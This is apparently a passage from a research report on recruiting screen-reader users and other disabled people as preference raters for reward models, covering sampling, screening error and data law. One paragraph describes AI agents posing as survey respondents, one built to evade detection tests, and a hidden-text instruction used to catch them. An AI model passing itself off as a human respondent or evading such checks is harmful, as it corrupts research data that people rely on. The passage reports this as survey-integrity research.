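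Participants trusted advice on forums because it came from people who had faced the same problem, but they had to piece it together from scattered replies, and listening to a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes. They valued AI tools for giving one direct answer.

Fourteen people are too few to show what share of blind users wants each of these things, but most of the wishes follow from how screen readers work, so they are probably common. Sighted raters may like numbered steps too, and then the majority's preference would help blind users. But sighted raters can't see whether the page's code marks the steps as a list. Without that marking, the steps look the same on screen, but the screen reader's jump keys don't work.

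There is good evidence that models change the form of their answers for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, but no good evidence that the changes help. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) presents NDBench, a set of 576 responses from a GPT-5 model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 24 questions for each of four invented user profiles in three settings. In the first, the model received no information about the user. In the second, it received a profile naming the user's condition and preferred style of answer. In the third, it also received four instructions, including to use headings, break tasks into steps and never advise users to hide their traits.

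Responses gained an average of 1.6 headings and 6 words per step with the profile alone, and 2.2 headings and 13 words per step with the instructions as well. With the profile and instructions together, they were about 22% longer than with no information. The proportion of lines in lists hardly changed. Words such as "maybe" and "might" fell from about two per response to fewer than one for every two responses with the profile, whether or not the instructions were added.

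Much of this is instruction following, since the profiles specified a format and the instructions asked for headings. Gupta and Buryi also had no neurodivergent people judge the answers. Someone with dyslexia might like the extra headings but not want to read 22% more text.

Their results on masking (hiding autistic traits to seem typical) are more informative. In one question, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Two AI judges scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. Adding the profile barely changed the average scores, which went from 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for the GPT model. Adding the instructions cut the scores by 44% and 36%, although other figures in the paper imply a drop of nearly half for both.

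Identifying the user as autistic was therefore not enough to change this advice. Elle similarly found that most reward models matched a group's opinions no better when the prompt named the group. An explicit rule works better, but someone has to decide what it should be. Gupta and Buryi base theirs on research that links masking to psychological distress. But the user in the example asked how to seem normal, and some autistic people would want a direct answer.

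### Whether the instructions work

Blind users also receive answers that are false or that nobody could follow without sight. ChatGPT told users to click a green button after they had said they were blind. One person Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed had been given Braille shortcuts for Word and Excel that don't exist. Another asked about JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, and received steps for Apple's VoiceOver.

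Such errors burden blind users more than sighted ones. A sighted person can often see at once that a button isn't there, but a blind person may have to go through the whole screen item by item before concluding that the answer was wrong. Wang and colleagues list this difficulty in checking an AI's output as one of three disability-specific patterns of harm.

Nine of the 14 blind participants wanted AI tools to admit uncertainty, for example by saying which version of a screen reader the steps apply to. Preference data could teach a model to do this, because admitting doubt is a matter of form, but such data is a poor way to teach the model which shortcuts exist. Raters who don't try the steps may also prefer a confident wrong answer to "I'm not sure", which would teach the reward model the opposite of what these users want.

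In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) measured the quality of answers across more kinds of disability. They used GPT-4o to write 234 everyday questions on subjects such as education and finance, then paired each with nine versions that mention a disability. For example, "How can parents support children's education at home?" became a question about children with vision impairments. They put all the questions to 21 language models. Another model scored each answer for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity, and a program rated the answer's tone from its words. The table shows how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the original.

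| Disability in the question | Lower quality (% of pairs) | More negative tone (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 48 | 60 |
| Neurological | 43 | 55 |
| Hearing | 42 | 67 |
| Mobility | 42 | 62 |
| Genetic and developmental | 41 | 51 |
| Mental health and behavioural | 37 | 44 |
| Learning | 37 | 49 |
| Vision | 37 | 52 |
| Sensory and cognitive | 36 | 56 |

The 48% for speech means that almost half of the answers scored at least slightly lower, not that answers were 48% worse. The measure doesn't count answers that scored higher. Random fluctuation alone would make many pairs worse and just as many better. But Panda and colleagues show that the average quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell when the question mentioned visual impairment, so chance doesn't explain everything.

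The disability questions are also more specialised, so a model could do worse on them without any prejudice. The cause makes little difference to a deaf person who needs the answer, but it matters to a developer because missing knowledge calls for better information about assistive technology, while raters could correct a prejudiced tone. The tone scores are weak evidence of prejudice, because an answer about hearing loss will contain words such as "loss" that the program counts as negative.

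The individual errors are more convincing than the percentages. Llama 3.1 8B recommended Braille for people with hearing impairments and wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments. For questions about speech impairments, models often gave generic advice or suggested tools meant for other disabilities. Most of the 21 models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But a rater who knows little about these disabilities could miss the remaining mistakes.

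### Disagreement among disabled people

Many of the disabled people who judged explanations for Phutane and colleagues found the models cold. But Gupta and Buryi cite a study in which autistic workers preferred AI advice on communication to advice written by people, partly because of its neutral tone. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of privacy in chatbots, quotes autistic workers who called a language model "the only thing I can trust". Training an assistant to be warmer with all disabled users might please those who found the models cold but annoy those who prefer a neutral tone.

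Even people with the same disability can need different answers. Eight of the 14 blind participants wanted instructions for their own combination of screen reader and browser, because a shortcut that works in JAWS may do nothing in VoiceOver. Some disabilities are also much better studied than others. About a third of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed mention blind or visually impaired people, and there is far less on motor, learning and cognitive disabilities. General claims about what disabled users want may therefore mostly reflect the needs of blind people.

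People with the same disability also judge the same sentence differently. Smith and colleagues measured how much participants agreed on which sentences were ableist, using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. If half of all answers to a yes-or-no question were yes, these values would mean that two people agreed 59% and 70% of the time.

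This disagreement limits how well any reward model could do. If every sentence divided the group to the same degree, a model that always predicted the majority judgment would match only about 71% of individual judgments at the lower kappa and 81% at the higher. An agreement rate of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible for a model that gives everyone the same answer.

Some of the disagreement may come from people being unsure of their own views. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) includes a preliminary study of how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels when labelling sentences for prejudice against autistic people, and the results showed that the task is hard. A developer can check raters' consistency by giving them some items twice. Averaging more ratings will cancel out random variation in a rater's answers, but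 if raters hold steady, opposing views, the average is a compromise that few of them may want.

A single "disabled users' preference" can also repeat the outvoting that it was supposed to fix. Suppose a developer trains a reward model only on disabled raters, in the same mix as the 170 disabled participants of Phutane and colleagues, of whom 32% were blind or had low vision. Assume that all of these use screen readers and, as in the earlier example, choose the table of options over the keyboard steps 10% of the time. If the other disabled raters choose the table 70% of the time, like everyone else, the pooled preference for the table is

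0.32 × 0.10 + 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.508

or 50.8%, so the table still wins. With a representative sample of disabled people, it would win easily. About one person in six is disabled, so if 1% of users rely on screen readers, they make up about 6% of disabled users, and the pooled preference for the table is 66.4%.

Grouping raters by type of disability helps, but many people belong to more than one group. More than half of the disabled participants in Phutane and colleagues' study reported several disabilities, as did about three-quarters of those in Smith and colleagues' study. The most useful grouping also depends on the question. When raters judge instructions for changing a phone's settings, it matters which screen reader they use, if any, and a medical label such as "low vision" doesn't specify that. Autistic people are the natural judges of a story about an autistic engineer, even though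 they will not all agree.

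## Choosing the aim, defining the group and confirming membership

A developer that wants to include screen-reader users in its preference data has to decide why it wants them there. It might want to give them the same vote as everyone else, find out what they prefer, or make sure the assistant works for them. Each aim needs different data, and a dataset built for one can be nearly useless for another.

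### Three aims

For a proportional vote in one shared model, the developer draws raters at random from its users and counts every choice equally. In the earlier example, the table of options wins with 69.4%. This result is acceptable by that standard, because each of the ten screen-reader users had as much influence as any other rater. The developer doesn't need to know which raters use screen readers.

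Estimating the group's own preferences accurately requires a record of who its members are and, as with the audits described earlier, often well over a hundred members. The estimate can then be used to produce a separate score for the group or to test the existing model, but it doesn't determine how much the group's preferences should count.

To guarantee a minimum quality, the developer has to check whether an answer works for members, not just which one they prefer. Suppose the developer wants at least 90% of the assistant's instructions to work for members. If 29 members each try one randomly chosen set of instructions and all succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that the target is met, since 0.9^29 is 0.047. If one member fails, the same confidence requires 46 members in total. Checking a minimum can therefore take fewer people than estimating a preference, but they have to carry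 out the instructions instead of just reading them.

These aims can conflict. The table wins the vote but fails the minimum if most members can't click the icon. One solution is to discard every answer that fails the minimum and let the majority choose among the rest. The winner might then be the answer that names the icon and lists the keystrokes.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne describes three roles that raters can play, which help to show when each aim makes sense. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may overrule them, so a proportional vote would be pointless. Extension can still support a minimum quality. For example, designers who have already decided that every instruction must work without a mouse can train raters to apply that rule.

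Under "evidence", raters supply information the designers lack. This role fits an estimate of the group's own preferences. To learn whether a shortcut works in JAWS, the developer should choose people who know JAWS, whatever their share of the population, and can treat disagreement as a sign that someone is wrong. If the developer wants to know what screen-reader users like, the raters should be typical of that group, and their disagreements are part of the answer.

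Under "authority", designers must follow raters' choices because of who the raters are. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature, which has standing because it is a random and representative sample of the public. That fits a proportional vote. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should take a stance on a politically controversial question.

A proportional vote is much harder to defend for the layout of answers. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. Screen-reader users would repeatedly lose votes on layout for the same reason. Coyne accepts that a developer may give a minority's choices extra weight in such cases, whether those choices are treated as evidence or as authority.

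Coyne would leave style largely to the designers, because it is their product and nobody else has a strong claim to decide. That seems right for tone, such as whether an answer sounds excited or neutral. But a table is a matter of style only for people who can see it. For someone listening to the answer, a table can determine whether they finish the task, so designers shouldn't decide whether to use one based on taste.

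A developer that mixes these roles might hire blind raters for their knowledge, then discard that knowledge by dropping those who disagree with sighted researchers' answer key. Coyne recommends collecting data separately for each quality. For example, a developer could let a sample of the public vote on political questions, ask disabled people which phrases demean them, and have screen-reader users try out instructions. This costs more than asking one pool of raters one general question, but a single pool can't suit all three purposes.

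### Who counts as a member

Different definitions of disability produce different groups. *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024) compares legal, medical, social and identity-based definitions. Even US laws define disability differently. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people who have an impairment that limits a major life activity, such as walking or sleeping, or whom others perceive as having one. Social Security disability benefits are for people who cannot do substantial paid work because of a condition that will last at least a year or end in death. A blind programmer with a full-time job is disabled under the first law but would generally not qualify under the second. A developer who recruited only benefit claimants would therefore miss many people who use a screen reader all day.

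A medical definition relies on a diagnosis, so it leaves out people who have no access to a doctor. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a US disability rights organisation, also counts people who worked out for themselves that they are autistic. The social model attributes disability to the barriers people face, which helps identify what to fix but is hard to turn into a screening question.

Asking people whether they identify as disabled misses many who have impairments. Aboulafia and colleagues cite a study in which 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment but only 12% identified as having a disability. Many of those conditions may have been minor, but stigma and fear of discrimination also discourage people from calling themselves disabled.

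Functional definitions of disability are based on what people have difficulty doing, so survey questions can avoid the word. The best known are the Washington Group questions, which statisticians working under the United Nations designed for censuses. The short version covers seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, washing or dressing, and communicating. Each question has four possible answers, from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". By the usual rule, a person counts as disabled if they report at least "a lot of difficulty" with one or more of the six.

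That cut-off has a large effect on official figures. The US Census Bureau asks yes-or-no questions and estimates that about 13% of Americans have a disability. When it proposed switching to graded answers with the Washington Group cut-off, disability experts and advocates calculated that the share would fall by nearly 40%, to about 8%. The Bureau dropped the plan after protests. A developer that wants its raters to match an official figure must therefore ask them the same questions that produced it.

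For the prompt about notification settings, "Do you use a screen reader?" is a better question than one about diagnosis or disability, because screen reader use is what makes one answer usable and the other not. It includes a dyslexic person who listens to text and leaves out a person with low vision who enlarges it, while a medical label might do the opposite. People can also answer it without calling themselves disabled.

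The wording of a question about screen reader use still needs care, because some sighted people may think a screen reader is a device for reading e-books. A sighted web developer who tests sites with a screen reader could also truthfully answer yes, but would choose between answers as a sighted person. Asking "Do you usually have a program such as JAWS, NVDA or VoiceOver read your screen aloud?" should prevent both problems. But a question about software is the wrong way to choose people to judge whether a story is demeaning.

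### How a 1% error makes half the group non-members

Suppose the developer asks 10,000 people whether they use a screen reader, and 1% of them do. If all 100 users say yes, and 1% of the other 9,900 wrongly say yes too, the developer recruits 199 people. Of these, 99 (49.7%) are not members of the group.

With the earlier rates of 10% for members and 70% for everyone else, the recruits' measured preference for the table is

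0.503 × 0.10 + 0.497 × 0.70 = 0.398

or about 40%. The developer would conclude that screen-reader users only mildly prefer the keyboard steps, although its question classified 99% of non-members correctly.

| Non-members who say yes | Share of recruits who are not members | Measured preference for the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 30% |
| 1% | 50% | 40% |
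| 2% | 66% | 50% |
| 8% | 89% | 63% |

The distortion is this large only because the group is rare. If 20% of people used screen readers, a 1% error would raise the measured preference from 10% to just 12%.

A developer who knows q, the share of recruits who are not members, can correct the average:

members' preference = (measured preference − q × 0.70) / (1 − q)

With q at 0.497, the formula gives the true 10%. But if the developer believes q is 0.4, the formula gives about 20%. Dividing by 1 − q also roughly doubles the margin of error. And the formula corrects only the average, so the developer still wouldn't know which labels to train on.

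Survey researchers met this problem when they disputed whether non-citizens vote in US elections. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*. If 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box, about 19 of them are counted as non-citizens. Since 70% of citizens vote, about 13 non-citizens will seem to have voted even if none did. In the real survey, 85 people said in both 2010 and 2012 that they were not citizens, and voting records showed that none of them had voted in 2010.

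*Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking* (Richman, Earnest and Chattha, 2016) replied that evidence of some non-citizen voting remains after such checks. Finding zero voters among 85 people doesn't rule it out, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. But both sides use repeated questions to identify the real members of a small group.

### False claims and AI-written answers

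An error rate of 0.1% is realistic when people tick the wrong box by accident, but far too low when a false answer brings paid work. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes an experiment in which 52.2% of a control group reported a recent flu shot. Among people who were offered $5 and told that only vaccinated people could take part, 63.1% reported one. This implies that about 23% of those without a recent shot claimed to have had one. Offering $20 instead of $5 did not produce more false claims.

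Chandler and Paolacci (2016) warn in *Lie for a Dime* that people who lie to qualify can outnumber honest recruits when the group is rare. They ran four studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe another study on the site, open only to people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 people began it, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have been honest people who didn't want the trouble, but probably not most.

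Researchers have caught people lying about disability too. *Data Quality*, a textbook from the survey company CloudResearch, lists vision impairment among the things participants have lied about. *A possible threat to data integrity* (2023) warns autism researchers about "scammers" who may pose as autistic people or as parents of autistic children.

The best recent measurement of false answers comes from *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 11,114 Americans from an online panel that anyone can join. The survey included four questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes. About 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four. If 8% of non-members falsely claimed to use a screen reader,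 about nine in ten recruits would be non-members, as in the last row of the table.

The table assumes that false members choose as other sighted people do, but careless ones may pick whichever option comes first. In Mercer's survey, putting an option at the top of the list raised its share by an average of 7 points. Random choices would pull the measured preference towards 50%. Mercer considers panels that recruit by random sampling largely immune to bogus respondents, because people can't sign themselves up.

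AI agents that fill in surveys are a newer problem, and estimates of their prevalence differ. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran the same survey on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, with 5,200 respondents, puts agents at 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else.

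The lower figures need some caution because Prolific paid for that study, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a critic's complaint that outsiders can't examine the company's detection tool. But Zhang and colleagues' tests can also flag humans who paste in text, so the two sets of results may not be far apart. For now, dishonest or careless people are probably the bigger problem on most platforms.

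Preference rating may attract more AI use than ordinary surveys do. An expert who knew Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that evaded those it targeted. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1, so using it would have lost money. But at 22.5 minutes per survey, the agent cost about $17 an hour to run, and specialist rating work can pay more than that. Raters can also ask a chatbot for help. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models at nearly a third in online tasks with a lot of text. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer a blind person would prefer, the label records the chatbot's guess.

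### Checks, and the members they exclude

The simplest check is to ask the same question again some weeks later. If 1% of non-members say yes by accident each time, and these errors are independent, only about one in 10,000 will say yes both times. But someone who lied to get the work will lie again. If half of the 99 false members are liars, about 50 of them will remain, and they will make up a third of the group. The check also removes real members whose sight varies from month to month or who have only just started using a screen reader.

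Screening works better when respondents can't tell which answer qualifies them. A developer can list screen readers among other tools, such as magnifiers and voice control, and include one that doesn't exist. When Mercer removed everyone who had said yes to an impossible question, the share of respondents who answered yes to at least ten of 15 ordinary questions fell from 7% to 1%. With a commercial screening service, the share was 2%, but the service rejected nearly half of all respondents, compared with 18% for the impossible questions. It therefore probably removed many more genuine respondents, which is a serious drawback when members of the group are hard to find.

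Researchers can use panel history to identify people who change their story for each study. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms such as Prolific keep lasting identities and records of past behaviour, though one of the five researchers who wrote it works for Prolific and another has advised the company. The most useful record is an answer about screen readers that the person gave before this study existed. New panel members have no such record, and neither do blind people who gave up on the platform because its surveys didn't work with their software.

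Automated tests for detecting AI can wrongly flag disabled people. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests hides an instruction in transparent text, which sighted people can't see but an AI agent can read. A screen reader will generally read it aloud too, so a blind person might follow the instruction and fail. Another test flags unusually few keystrokes, which dictation software also produces. The 2.4% false-alarm rate doesn't show how often screen-reader users are flagged, because a group of 211 people would include only about two of them if 1% of people use screen readers. *Methods to reduce fraudulent participation and highlight autistic voices in research* (2024) raises the same concern about autistic people.

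Mercer's results suggest that checking identity documents is not a safer way to confirm membership. Researchers asked respondents for a name and address and kept only the 36% whom they could match to a voter file. The share who said yes to almost everything rose from 7% to 12%, because the people who refused to give their details were mostly genuine. Disabled people who fear discrimination have an extra reason to refuse.

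Organisations of blind people can confirm membership without giving the developer anyone's medical details. This is probably the best protection against impostors seeking payment, but it leaves out people who have recently lost their sight, don't think of themselves as disabled or live far from any such organisation. Kusterbeck quotes a researcher who warns that recruiting through channels such as hospitals instead of social media makes samples less diverse.

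A short video call in which the person uses their screen reader is also hard to fake. But some people can't or won't appear on camera, and *‘Imposter participants’ in online qualitative research* notes that many participants need the option of using the telephone instead.

Since every check excludes someone, a developer should offer several and record which one each member passed, so that it can compare choices between the groups. If members whom an organisation confirmed choose the table 10% of the time, and those who only answered a question choose it 40% of the time, about half of the second group may be false members. The gap could also come from real differences between people who join organisations and people who don't, so the developer should have some of the second group do the video or telephone check before it discards that group's labels.

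### Recording disability lawfully

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a disability as health data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Asking about software instead of disability probably doesn't avoid this restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that it also covers information from which someone's health can be inferred.

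For raters, the obvious exception is explicit consent. Raters must be free to refuse, and it is doubtful that they are if they would lose their jobs, so a developer should have other work to offer those who refuse. Consent is much harder to obtain from an assistant's ordinary users, and a developer who guesses from their conversations which of them are blind has not asked for it.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate exception for detecting and correcting bias. As first adopted, it applied to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and only where the data were strictly necessary. The developer had to restrict access to the data, delete them once it had corrected the bias, and show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. A general-purpose assistant usually fell outside this exception.

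In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For bias detection, it wanted to extend the exception to other AI systems and models and to relax the test of strict necessity. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, asked to restore the strict test. Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A developer would be wise to plan for the strict test and to get raters' consent anyway.

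The changes to the GDPR are moving more slowly. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that member states agreed their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026. That position would make more personal data available for AI training, but it is not yet law.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts what employers may ask job applicants about disability, so a vendor that hires raters as employees can't simply add a disability question to its application form. It should get legal advice on when and how to ask for volunteers.

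Aboulafia and colleagues recommend collecting only the data a project needs, using them only for the agreed purpose, and deleting them afterwards. Asking raters for a yes-or-no answer about screen readers, and storing it separately from their names, meets the first recommendation better than asking for a diagnosis. However, once the developer deletes the record of who belonged to the group, it can no longer use members' preference labels to test whether its next reward model agrees with the group. Before asking for consent, the developer should therefore decide how long it will need the record.

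## Finding and recruiting enough members of a rare group

Suppose a developer wants 400 screen-reader users. On the earlier assumptions, 165 are enough to audit its reward model to within 2.5 points, which leaves 235 to supply training data. If 1% of people use a screen reader, the developer needs about 40,000 people to answer a screening question to find 400 who do. If only 80% of people answer and only 60% of the screen-reader users accept the work, it has to approach about 83,000 people.

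Asking one short screening question is cheap, though. Assuming 20 cents per answer, $20 per rating session and no refusals, the developer would spend about $7,900 screening out 39,600 people and $8,000 on rating sessions with the 400 members. Most survey techniques for rare groups try to reduce the screening cost. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) reviews the main ones, with several examples from surveys of deaf and disabled people.

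### Screening a large sample

The basic method is to draw a random sample from a list of the whole population, ask each person in the sample a short question and keep those who qualify. This method requires a list that includes the group and a rough idea of how common the group is. One British survey of disabled people mailed screening questionnaires to 250,000 households, and 85.6% replied.

If the developer doesn't know how common the group is, it can screen in stages. Suppose it needs 400 members and the group's share is between 0.5% and 2%. The developer first screens 20,000 people, which would be enough if the share were 2%. If it finds only 200 members, the share is probably about 1%, and screening another 20,000 people should supply the other 200.

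Screening fails when the method of contact doesn't reach members of the group. Kalton and Anderson cite a study in which calls to random telephone numbers reached too few deaf people. An online questionnaire that doesn't work with a screen reader would similarly miss blind people, and the developer could easily mistake the low count for low prevalence.

Several projects can share the cost by asking about several rare traits at once. Paid platforms already do this. For example, Prolific asks its participants about long-term disabilities in advance, and Smith and colleagues used those categories to recruit seven groups. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) points out that selecting members of a group is fairly simple when a list already records who belongs to it. But the recorded category may not be the one the developer needs, since many people with a vision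 impairment don't use a screen reader. The platform may also be too small. If 1% of its participants use screen readers, a pool of 20,000 contains only about 200 of them.

Extra requirements make the search much longer. Smith and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree and some training or coursework on disability or diversity. If a third of screen-reader users have a degree, finding 400 with one would take 120,000 screening answers.

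The developer can contact fewer people if it also asks them about their relatives. It must then ask each member how many people could have named them, because someone with five siblings is more likely to be found than an only child. But people may not know whether a relative belongs to the group, and Kalton and Anderson see an ethical problem in approaching someone after a sibling has disclosed that person's illness. For disability, it would be better to ask the relative to pass on an invitation.

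### Screening more heavily where members concentrate

Sometimes the developer knows where members are more common. It can then divide the population into strata, meaning non-overlapping parts, and screen a larger fraction of the stratum with more members. Let P_high and P_low be the shares of members in the two strata. Let c be the cost of a member's full session divided by the cost of turning away a non-member. Kalton and Anderson's formula for the best ratio of the two screening fractions is equivalent to

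f_high / f_low = √( P_high × [(c − 1) × P_low + 1] / (P_low × [(c − 1) × P_high + 1]) )

The formula assumes random sampling within each stratum and that members' answers vary equally in both. If a full session costs no more than a screening answer, c is 1 and the ratio is √(P_high / P_low). The square root appears because screening only the stratum where the group is more common would be cheap but would leave too few members from the other stratum to represent it.

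Suppose 16% of a platform's participants have said they are disabled, and this group includes 80% of the platform's screen-reader users. Then 5% of this group uses a screen reader, compared with 0.24% of everyone else. At the assumed prices, c is 100, so the developer should screen this group at about 2.1 times the rate it uses for everyone else.

The developer would screen about 7,800 people in the first stratum and 19,600 in the second, and find 436 members. These give only the same precision as 400 members from an even sample, because weighting the strata back to their true sizes loses some precision. The total cost still falls 11%, from about $15,900 to $14,100.

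| Cost of a session relative to screening (c) | How much more heavily to screen the first stratum | Saving for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 times | 41% |
| 10 | 3.8 times | 34% |
| 50 | 2.6 times | 19% |
| 100 | 2.1 times | 11% |
| 200 | 1.7 times | 5% |

Oversampling reduces only the cost of screening, so it saves less as rating sessions become more expensive. Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, found the same pattern with real populations. Screening more heavily in census blocks with many Black residents reduced the variance of an estimate by 43.7% at the same cost when c was 1, but by only 5.7% when c was 20. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up 0.9% of the population, the reduction fell more slowly, from 44.7% to 25.9%, because screening takes a larger share of the budget for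 a rarer group.

Oversampling gains little if members are spread fairly evenly across the pool. If they were equally common everywhere, the formula would give a ratio of 1 and no saving, because a thousand screening questions would find the same number of members wherever the developer asked them. Suppose the developer instead picks an age group that makes up 16% of the pool and in which 2% use screen readers, twice the average. This stratum contains only 32% of the screen-reader users, and the saving is 4% even with c at 1. A good stratum therefore needs both a high proportion of members and most of the group. In one of Kalton and Anderson's examples, half the people in the stratum are members, but the stratum contains only half of the group, and the variance falls by 28% with c at 1.

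Screening only the people who have said they are disabled would take 8,000 screening answers and cost about $9,500, a saving of 40%. But it would exclude the fifth of screen-reader users who don't describe themselves as disabled. If those users choose the table of options 40% of the time and the rest choose it 10% of the time, the developer would measure 10% when the true average is 16%. Kalton and Anderson accept this shortcut only when the excluded group is small and not too different from the rest.

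### A cheap question before an expensive check

Some ways of confirming membership cost too much to use on everyone. Suppose a video call in which someone shows that they use a screen reader costs $8. Calling all 40,000 people would cost $320,000. In two-phase sampling, the developer asks everyone the 20-cent question first and calls only those who say yes. With the 1% false-positive rate from the previous section, the developer would make 796 calls for about $6,400, plus $8,000 for the questions.

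Kalton and Anderson cite the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule of thumb that the second step should cost at least six times as much as the first, and preferably 40 times or more. Here the second step, the video call, costs 40 times as much as the first, the question.

Members who wrongly answer no to the first question are a bigger problem than non-members who answer yes, because the developer calls only the people who answer yes. If 0.1% of the roughly 39,200 people who said no were members, the developer would miss about 39 members, nearly a tenth of the group. It could call a random sample of the people who said no, but at that rate a thousand calls would find only about one member.

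A broad first question is more practical than a narrow one. In a study of children's hearing, researchers set a lower threshold for hearing loss in the home test than in the laboratory test that followed. A developer could similarly first ask people whether any software reads text aloud to them, then find out in a follow-up call what they use and how often.

### Combining several lists

No complete list of screen-reader users exists, but there are partial ones, such as the members of a blind people's organisation, the borrowers of a talking-book library and the customers who have contacted a company's accessibility helpline. The developer draws a sample from each list and also screens some of the general population to find screen-reader users who are on none of the lists.

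In the 1960s, researchers studying deaf people in Washington built a list from organisations, schools, social agencies and deaf informants, and included everyone on it who was eligible. They then sampled one in 120 of the area's population to see whom the list had missed.

People who appear on two lists are more likely to be selected. If the developer samples one list at rate p and another, independently, at rate q, someone on both has a p + q − pq chance of being selected. With rates of 50% and 20%, that is 60%. To correct for this, the developer has to know which lists each person is on. Misspelt names and old addresses make the lists hard to match, and people may not remember which ones they joined.

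Access may be a bigger obstacle. Kalton and Anderson report that many hospitals and pharmacies refuse to let researchers contact their patients. A library might agree to send invitations without sharing names. The developer could still set the sampling rate, but it would have to ask respondents which other lists they are on.

### Recruiting through members' contacts

*Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced a method for sampling hidden groups, which have no membership list and whose members may find it risky to identify themselves. Researchers start with a few members, called seeds, and usually give each three coupons to pass on to other members they know. They pay every participant for taking part and for each person they recruit. Recruits receive coupons too, and this continues until the sample is large enough.

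Members who know many others are more likely to receive a coupon. The usual correction divides each person's weight by their number of contacts:

estimate = Σ (answer / contacts) / Σ (1 / contacts)

Suppose 300 recruits with 30 contacts each choose the table 10% of the time, and 100 recruits with five contacts each choose it 30% of the time. The plain average is 15%, but the weighted estimate is 23% because the less connected recruits represent many others whom the coupons didn't reach.

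The correction works on average, but a single study can still be far off. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated the method on 85 real social networks in which they knew everyone's characteristics. They drew 10,000 samples of 500 from each network, with every assumption of the method met. The estimates had almost no bias, but the median design effect was 5.9 in networks of school pupils and 11.0 in a network of people at high risk of HIV. With those design effects, estimates from 400 recruits would be about as precise as estimates from 68 and 36 members drawn at random, respectively. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 62% and 52% of the time.

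Coupon-based recruitment gives imprecise estimates because people tend to know others like themselves, so a chain of coupons can stay in one part of the network. For preference data, the loss of precision depends on whether members who know each other want similar answers. People who met on a course about the JAWS screen reader probably want similar answers, at least to questions about keyboard shortcuts.

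Real recruitment can also be biased. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, tested the method on 2,402 male heads of household in rural Uganda for whom they already had census data. Ten seeds led to a sample of 927 men. Recruiters reported offering coupons to 33% of men aged 50 and over but only 18% of men in their twenties, probably because neighbours didn't regard young unmarried men as heads of household. Of the men offered a coupon, 85% of the poorest took part, compared with 69% of the richest, who may have cared less about a reward worth about a dollar. Weighting by number of contacts didn't correct either problem.

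Both could easily occur with screen-reader users. A blind recruiter might not think to give a coupon to a dyslexic colleague who listens to documents, and a well-paid programmer may ignore a $20 reward. The developer can ask recruiters who they offered coupons to, then give more weight to participants from groups that tended not to respond. When McCreesh and colleagues did this, their error on wealth fell by 38%, but their error on age barely changed because most of the missing young men had never been offered a coupon.

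Recruiting through referrals needs members who know one another, as many deaf people do. It would work badly for people who use voice control because of a wrist injury and may never have met anyone else who does. Payment for referrals also attracts impostors. Goel and Salganik (2009) note that people who don't use drugs often try to join studies of drug injectors for the money.

### Venues and disability organisations

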